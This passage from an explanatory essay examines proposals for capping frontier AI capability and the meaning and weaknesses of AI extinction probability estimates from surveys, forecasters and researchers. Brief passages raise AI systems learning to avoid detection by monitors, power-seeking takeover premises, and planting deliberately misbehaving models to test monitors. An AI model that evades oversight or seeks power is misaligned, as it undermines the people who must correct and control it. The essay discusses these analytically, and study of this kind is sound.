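In the model above, a 75-day wait at each step would make ten steps take at least two years. That would give people more time to study each AI model, but each new one could still be far more capable than the last. The exemption for safety research could also weaken the rule, because the same experiment can make an AI model both safer and more useful.

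On 22 November, Pachocki proposed a different limit, a ceiling on model capability that companies would agree not to exceed until they can monitor their models better. One possible measure is how well a model predicts the next piece of text, where a lower score is better. On a fixed sample of OpenAI's internal code, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Pachocki says new capabilities might appear around 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know what they would be.

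With a ceiling, companies would not have to argue after each incident about whether it was alarming enough to stop. But a ceiling would be hard to measure. Exame notes that companies use different data, and that training after pretraining can make a model more capable without changing this score. Pachocki therefore wants to combine several measures.

So far, none of this is binding. Pachocki's essay did not announce an agreement. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, answered Amodei's second essay within hours, but they proposed flexible limits on how far a superintelligence could exceed human intelligence. The accord that President Trump and six technology companies signed in September, which the Associated Press reported, is voluntary. In October, scientists called for an international body, but governments would have to create it and give it powers.

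### Two ways to read the response

An optimist could say that the warnings worked. Within five months of an attack that killed nobody, OpenAI had cancelled a release, Anthropic had delayed a training run, and the heads of both companies were asking for limits on themselves. This response makes Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that people respond badly to shocks look too sweeping.

A pessimist could say each response was brief or required little sacrifice, and that the race continued. OpenAI released a more powerful model soon after its August pause. Anthropic kept selling new models throughout. Companies chose the length of their own pauses, and governments required almost nothing.

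Both accounts are accurate, and they differ mainly in what they predict. If people do respond to warnings, we should expect Anthropic to be willing to extend its delay beyond January if its security falls short, and to let outside evaluators check the reasons. We should also expect rivals to slow down instead of using the time to catch up, governments to turn at least some of the proposals into law, and companies to keep to their limits even after losing customers or a lead as a result. A worse incident should lead to a longer pause.

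If responses to warnings were only brief, companies would probably resume work on schedule, whether or not they had met their own standards, and drop restrictions when a competitor got ahead. Proposed laws would probably lose support once news coverage faded. Later incidents might cause less alarm than the first, even if they did more harm, because people had become used to them.

A drop in incidents would be hard to interpret, because developers might have learned to make AIs safer or the AIs might have learned not to get caught. To find out which, a company could secretly train a few models to misbehave and see whether its own monitors noticed. If the monitors caught nearly all of these models, fewer incidents would be good news, but if they missed most of them, the drop would be very weak evidence that the next model was safe.

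## What the probability estimates measure

People often sum up their view of these arguments in one number, their p(doom). Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* points out that some people use the term to mean human extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control. The numbers also cover different periods, and some apply only if nobody slows AI down.

| Person or group | Event | Period | Condition | Figure |
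|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, September 2026 | AI kills everyone | Within a decade | None given | About 10% |
| Evan Hubinger, September 2026 | AI kills everyone | Within a decade | None given | Over 10% |
| Marcus Williams, September 2026 | Extinction | Within three years | No regulation or coordinated slowdown | 70% |
| Geoffrey Irving, 2026 | Extinction | None given | None given | About 50% |
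| Neel Nanda, 2026 | Extinction | None given | None given | At least 10% |
| Nikola Jurkovic, November 2026 | Humanity destroyed or disempowered | By the end of 2030 | No deliberate slowdown | About 50% |
| MIRI's research leadership | Extinction | None given | No aggressive near-term policy response | Over 90% |
| Roman Yampolskiy | AI ends humanity | None given | None given | 99.99% or more |
| Dario Amodei, October 2023 | Catastrophe on the scale of civilisation | None given | None given | 10–25% |
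| Yann LeCun | Existential catastrophe | None given | None given | No number, but less likely than a nuclear holocaust |

The figures from Hinton, Hubinger, Amodei and Yudkowsky are answers to different questions, although IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* calls them "different numbers on the same claim". Some of the figures also change meaning when other people repeat them.

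### Where the figures come from

Hinton and Hubinger gave their figures within the same two days. On 8 September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote, in posts reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that he personally put the chance at more than 10 percent within the next decade. He was worried about a future superintelligence and considered the risk from present chatbots low.

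The next day, a BBC presenter asked Hinton whether he believed there was a greater than 10 percent chance that AI could kill all humans within a decade. NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* reports that he called 10 percent "not an unreasonable estimate", but said that nobody knew how to estimate the risk. He was judging the presenter's number, so his answer and Hubinger's are not independent estimates. NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?* adds that he thought it would be very foolish to assume a risk as low as 1 percent.

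A small change in wording can change the period an estimate covers. The Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* correctly gives Hubinger's period as the next decade, but the summary above the article gives it as "this decade", which would end about six years sooner.

Jurkovic, an AI researcher, published a letter to his loved ones on 26 November. Webdunia's *‘2027 में कोविड से भी बड़ा संकट ला सकता है AI'* reports that he put the chance of humanity being destroyed or disempowered by the end of 2030 at close to 50% unless frontier AI is deliberately slowed. The headline of Deccan Chronicle's *AI Poses 50% Risk to Humanity by 2030, Researcher Warns* (2026) omits that condition and the possibility that people survive but are disempowered.

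Assuming no slowdown can change an estimate a lot. Suppose someone agrees with Jurkovic that the risk is 50 percent without a slowdown, but also thinks there is a 40 percent chance of a slowdown that would reduce the risk to 10 percent. Their overall estimate is 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 10, or 34 percent. Williams, who works at OpenAI, attached a similar condition to his 70 percent estimate, according to the 2026 essay *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*

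Irving and Google DeepMind's Nanda gave their figures in interviews with the non-profit Palisade Research. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and accepts that they are not a representative sample. Nanda called his figure "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

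On a podcast in October 2023, Amodei put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation at 10 to 25 percent. He included people misusing AI and countries fighting over it. Some of those disasters would leave survivors who could rebuild, so his range is not an estimate of the probability of extinction.

Reports give different figures for Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety. Axios gives 99.99 percent, which leaves humanity a 1 in 10,000 chance, and Windows Central's *AI expert Roman Yampolskiy warns of 99% job loss by 2030* gives 99.999999 percent, which leaves a 1 in 100 million chance. It is hard to imagine what evidence could distinguish the two estimates.

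### How the period changes the number

In December 2024, Hinton put the chance of extinction at 10 to 20 percent over the next three decades, as 24sata's *Umjetna inteligencija predviđa budućnost. Dio scenarija je jako uznemirujuć* reports from the Guardian. His "10 percent" of September 2026 may look like the bottom of the same range, but it covers a third of the time. If a risk has the same probability p in every decade, the risk over n decades is

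1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>

By this formula, a probability of 10 percent per decade is equivalent to 27 percent over three decades. The older range is equivalent to only 3.5 to 7 percent per decade.

In October 2026, Hinton again gave the Guardian a figure of 10 to 20 percent for the next few decades, according to 凤凰网's Chinese report of the interview, *辛顿回怼黄仁勋：AI灭绝人类的概率，是10%到20%* (2026). The two 2026 figures are consistent only if most of the danger falls in the first decade. A simpler explanation is that he doesn't mean them that precisely. He told the Guardian that he was not predicting anything and only wanted to convey that something extremely serious could really happen.

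The period an estimate covers also helps explain Yampolskiy's near-certainty. He argues that keeping a superintelligence safe forever is like building a perpetual motion machine, because someone would have to write the most complex software ever and keep it free of bugs for a century or more. If control had a 5 percent chance of failing fatally each year, the chance of disaster would be about 40 percent over ten years but more than 99 percent over a hundred. Someone could therefore agree with him about the long run and still expect to survive the next decade.

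### What the surveys asked

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known survey, which the research group AI Impacts conducted among 2,778 researchers who had published in six leading venues. In October 2023, 1,321 of them estimated the probability that further progress in AI would lead to human extinction or to a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The median estimate was 5 percent and the mean was 16.2 percent.

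A few high answers can raise the mean without moving the median. If nine people say 5 percent and one says 95 percent, the median is 5 percent and the mean is 14 percent. Answers in the survey ranged from 0 to 100 percent, so neither the median nor the mean describes a shared view. Grace and colleagues report that 68 percent of respondents thought good outcomes from very advanced AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists gave at least a 5 percent chance to extremely bad outcomes.

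AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts invited 19,874 researchers, about a tenth replied, and 1,580 remained after it removed people it had invited by mistake. On the same question, the median rose from 5 to 10 percent, but the mean rose only from 16.2 to 18.3 percent. Since people tend to answer in round numbers, a modest shift in opinion can double the median, so the doubling probably exaggerates the change.

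In Portfolio's combined results for the three versions of the question, 51 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance and 26 percent gave at least a 25 percent chance. AI Impacts thinks its sample probably includes too few researchers from the leading companies, which now publish less. The answers also predate the attack on Hugging Face by a year and a half.

Because many researchers did not reply, worried ones may be over-represented. A commenter on a forum post by AI Impacts considered what would happen if worried researchers were three times as likely to answer as others, but thought such a large effect implausible because the invitation described the survey as being about progress in AI. In the new survey, correcting for an effect of that size would reduce the share giving extinction or something similar at least a 10 percent chance from 51 percent to about 26 percent, which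 would still be striking.

The estimates depend heavily on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, a 2026 paper, reports that the audience at a Harvard event gave an average of 50.5 percent on an adapted version of the AI Impacts question before the event began. The audience had chosen to attend a talk on the subject, and their version of the question asked about "unimpeded" AI development.

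*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, another 2026 paper, put the question to 241 language models from 33 developers. The resulting 10% estimate matches the new survey's median, but it is not independent support, since models learn from text that people have written, including articles about these surveys.

### One question, two endpoints

The survey question asks for a single probability covering both extinction and "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Two researchers could both answer 10 percent even if one assigns 9 percent to extinction and 1 percent to disempowerment with survivors, and the other assigns the reverse. The published answers can't show which view is more common. A newspaper that reports the median as the chance that AI will kill everyone is therefore presenting an upper limit as an estimate.

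Someone's estimate could be much higher than their probability of extinction alone. If a 10 percent estimate consisted entirely of AI takeovers, and Greenblatt is right that a quarter of takeovers would end in extinction, the probability of extinction would be 2.5 percent. Respondents also have to decide for themselves whether a comfortable but powerless humanity counts as "similarly severe". Those who count it will give a higher number than those who expect the same future but don't.

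In 2023, AI Impacts asked some respondents a narrower question, about the chance that *human inability to control* advanced AI would cause the same outcome. The median was 10 percent, twice the median for the general question, even though losing control is only one way AI could cause that outcome. Respondents apparently found the outcome more likely when the question included a way it could happen.

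Answers to questions about dates are at least as sensitive to wording. In the new survey, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but a 50% chance that AI would be able to automate every occupation by 2098. The gap was wider in the 2023 survey, at 69 years. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 review of forecasting methods, treats that gap as a sign of how much wording affects expert answers.

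Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports the objection that asking about extinction at all promotes the idea. Another study gives this some support. It asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about their main concern, and only 3 percent named existential risk, Portfolio reports. This suggests that few researchers had the subject at the front of their minds, but it doesn't contradict the AI Impacts survey, because someone can think extinction has a 10 percent chance and still worry more about disinformation, which is far more likely.

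Like "doom", the word "catastrophic" can describe outcomes of very different severity. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 study, 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 risks each had more than a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. But the study's examples of a catastrophe included a financial loss of more than $100 billion, and the stock market can lose more than that in a week.

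### Forecasters and specialists

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which participants forecast the endpoints separately. The 169 participants included 89 superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting political and economic events. The others were mostly specialists in particular risks. All participants made their own forecasts, then spent months debating in teams, with prizes for persuasive arguments.

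| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters (median) | AI specialists (median) |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction | 0.38% | 3% |
| AI kills at least 10% of people within five years | 2.13% | 12% |

The specialists' figure for extinction is about eight times as high as the superforecasters', and months of debate did little to narrow the gap. The tournament counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people remained. That definition includes cases where a few thousand people survive and later repopulate the Earth, so the figures for literal extinction should be slightly lower.

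The two groups seem to disagree mostly about whether AI will cause a catastrophe, and much less about whether one would end in extinction. Dividing the first row by the second suggests that superforecasters would expect about 18 percent of these AI catastrophes to end in extinction, and specialists about 25 percent. This calculation is rough because the medians may come from different people.

### Carlsmith's calculation

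In his 2022 report, Carlsmith tries to show how he arrives at his probability of an existential catastrophe by 2070. He divides the path to catastrophe into six premises and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true.

| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI with advanced abilities that plans and understands its strategic situation | 65% | 65% |
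| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy it | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build such AI so that it won't seek power in unintended ways than to build attractive systems that will | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in this way, causing more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
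| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Multiplying the probabilities Carlsmith gives his premises yields about 5 percent. None of the premises requires anyone to die, so this figure is not a probability of extinction. It also leaves out misuse, a coup by people with obedient AI, and gradual disempowerment. Carlsmith first circulated these figures in 2021, and in May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10 percent.

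Dividing the question into premises makes it easier to see where people disagree, but it doesn't settle the disagreement. Several reviewers of the report gave their own probabilities for the premises. Thorstad's combined estimate was 0.00002 percent, Tarsney's was 3.5 percent, and Soares's was more than 77 percent.

### Whether multiplying makes the answer too low

Yudkowsky calls one objection to this method the multiple-stage fallacy. Almost any event will look unlikely if someone divides it into enough steps and hesitates to give any of them a probability near 100 percent. In August 2015, the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. At 50 percent each, his overall chance was about 2 percent. Trump won the nomination. One problem with the calculation was that a candidate who has survived four stages is probably stronger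 than he first seemed, so his chance at the fifth should be higher.

Small doubts about each premise compound quickly. If Carlsmith had doubted every premise twice as much as he should have, correcting this would raise his estimate from 5 percent to 29 percent. The objection also applies to the opposite mistake of ignoring other routes to the same disaster.

Multiplying the probabilities is correct if each one assumes that the earlier premises are true, as Carlsmith's are meant to. His 95 percent for the last premise also shows that he was willing to assign a high probability. People who don't break the question down can instead overestimate the probability, since a vivid story may seem likely even though it depends on many things all happening.

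One way to check for the multiple-stage fallacy is to combine the steps. Carlsmith's figures imply a 52 percent chance that the first two premises are both true, a 26 percent chance of the next two given the first two, and a 38 percent chance of the last two given the rest. Someone could estimate these three probabilities directly. If they came out much higher, either the original steps put the chance of disaster too low or the new estimates put it too high. The fallacy is a good reason to check a low answer, but it doesn't show which higher answer is right.

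### Christiano's separate figures

One person can honestly give several probabilities of "doom", depending on which outcome is meant. Paul Christiano did so in an April 2023 post, "My views on 'doom'", which he wrote because people kept asking for his p(doom) and confusing different outcomes.

| Outcome | Christiano's figure | How it divides |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% | 15% by AI that humans build, 7% later, by AI that those systems build |
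| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% | 11% because of a takeover, 9% for other reasons, such as war |
| Humanity irreversibly ruins its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% | 22% takeover, 9% mass death without one, 15% other ways |

He uses "powerful AI" to mean AI that makes human labour obsolete. His p(doom) could be 11, 20, 22 or 46 percent depending on the question, and none of these is the probability that everyone dies. His figures imply that only about half of takeovers would kill most people. The 46 percent figure is more than twice the 22 percent chance of a takeover because it also includes permanent dystopias and bad decisions that people make for themselves.

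Christiano warned readers not to take his exact numbers seriously, saying he might give 50 percent one day and 33 or 66 the next without having learned anything new. In September 2026 he said he now saw a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term, as *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports. This statement is more urgent than his 2023 post, but it does not show how much his estimates have changed.

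### Why experts disagree

After its tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. The worried group, all specialists, gave a 20 percent chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. The sceptics, mainly superforecasters, gave 0.12 percent. They spent weeks reading each other's arguments and looking for the questions that divided them, but neither group moved much towards the other.

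The two groups agreed much more about the distant future. The worried group gave a 40 percent chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years, and the sceptics gave 30 percent. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon AI would become powerful enough to do such harm and how bad the result would be. The sceptics expected the world to change slowly, as it usually has, while the worried group thought the past was a poor guide to sharing the world with something more intelligent than humans.

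The participants also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best they found was whether an organisation such as METR would conclude that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to narrow the 20-percentage-point gap between the groups by only about one point. If they are right, evidence from the next few years is unlikely to end the argument.

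Koçak, Puranam and Truong reach a similar conclusion in *Why They Disagree* (2026) from a very different source, 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast. They used language models to extract guests' arguments about AI and compared every optimistic argument about existential risk with every pessimistic one. They then looked for root disagreements, meaning those that would remain even if the speakers settled all the others.

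| Type of root disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| How one thing causes another | 40.1% |
| What will happen | 25.7% |
| What is true now | 19.0% |
| What is good or bad | 11.1% |

LeCun and Yampolskiy, for example, both treat extinction as unacceptable, but they expect AI to develop differently. LeCun expects gradual improvement, with many good AI systems limiting the damage from a bad one, while Yampolskiy expects systems that modify themselves and failures that nobody can reverse. Their views of the risk follow fairly naturally from these expectations.

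The podcast is a narrow source because the host selects the guests, who then decide what to say. Koçak and colleagues also rely on models to fill in speakers' unstated premises, although two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of the 200 arguments they checked. Values may matter more than these results suggest when people discuss comfortable disempowerment instead of extinction.

### Whether anyone can be calibrated about extinction

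Forecasters are calibrated if the events they rate as 10 percent likely happen about 10 percent of the time. Weather forecasters can check this within weeks because they make hundreds of similar forecasts. Nobody can check a probability of human extinction this way, because extinction can happen only once and would leave no one to record it.

Ordinary scoring methods also give forecasters an incentive to understate the risk of extinction. A common method squares the difference between the forecast and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If humanity survives the decade, a person who gave extinction a 1 percent chance scores 0.0001, and a person who gave it 10 percent scores 0.01. Nobody would be alive to score the forecasts after an extinction, so whenever they can be scored, the lower forecast gets the better score, however high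 the real risk was.

Survival is also weak evidence about the size of the risk. Suppose someone thinks the true risk of catastrophe over the next decade is equally likely to be 1 percent or 10 percent. If the decade passes without a catastrophe, they should still think there is about a 48 percent chance that the risk was 10 percent.

One alternative is to score people on how well they predict each other's answers, though a panel could do this perfectly and still be wrong about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute has used such questions with its panel of experts, but the results are easy to misread. A discussion of *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's announcement of the panel, describes a correction to a result that the institute had presented as an ordinary probability. The experts had actually predicted that 23 percent of the panel would say AI in 2030 best matched a scenario of rapid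 progress.

Forecasters can also build up a record on related questions that resolve sooner. Early results from the 2022 tournament are not encouraging. Superforecasters gave a 2.3 percent chance, and specialists 8.6 percent, that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI systems reached gold-medal level that summer. This is evidence against low estimates that depend on slow progress. It is much weaker evidence about whether a capable AI would want to take over, so it isn't enough to calibrate the estimates of 0.38 percent and 3 percent.

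Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, says that Hinton's number isn't based on science or research. Hinton has more or less agreed, telling CNN that anyone who gives such probabilities is making a wild guess. He told the Guardian that nobody would get into a car if they heard it had a 10 percent chance of rolling over, and that he meant his number to show that the risk is serious. A figure of 8 or 15 percent would serve that purpose about as well.

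Rough numbers can still help people make decisions. Suppose a precaution is worth taking if the risk of extinction is above 1 percent. People who estimate the risk at 5 percent and people who estimate it at 50 percent should then both support the precaution, without having to settle who is right. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38 percent is below that threshold and the specialists' 3 percent is above it, so their disagreement is the one worth resolving for this decision.
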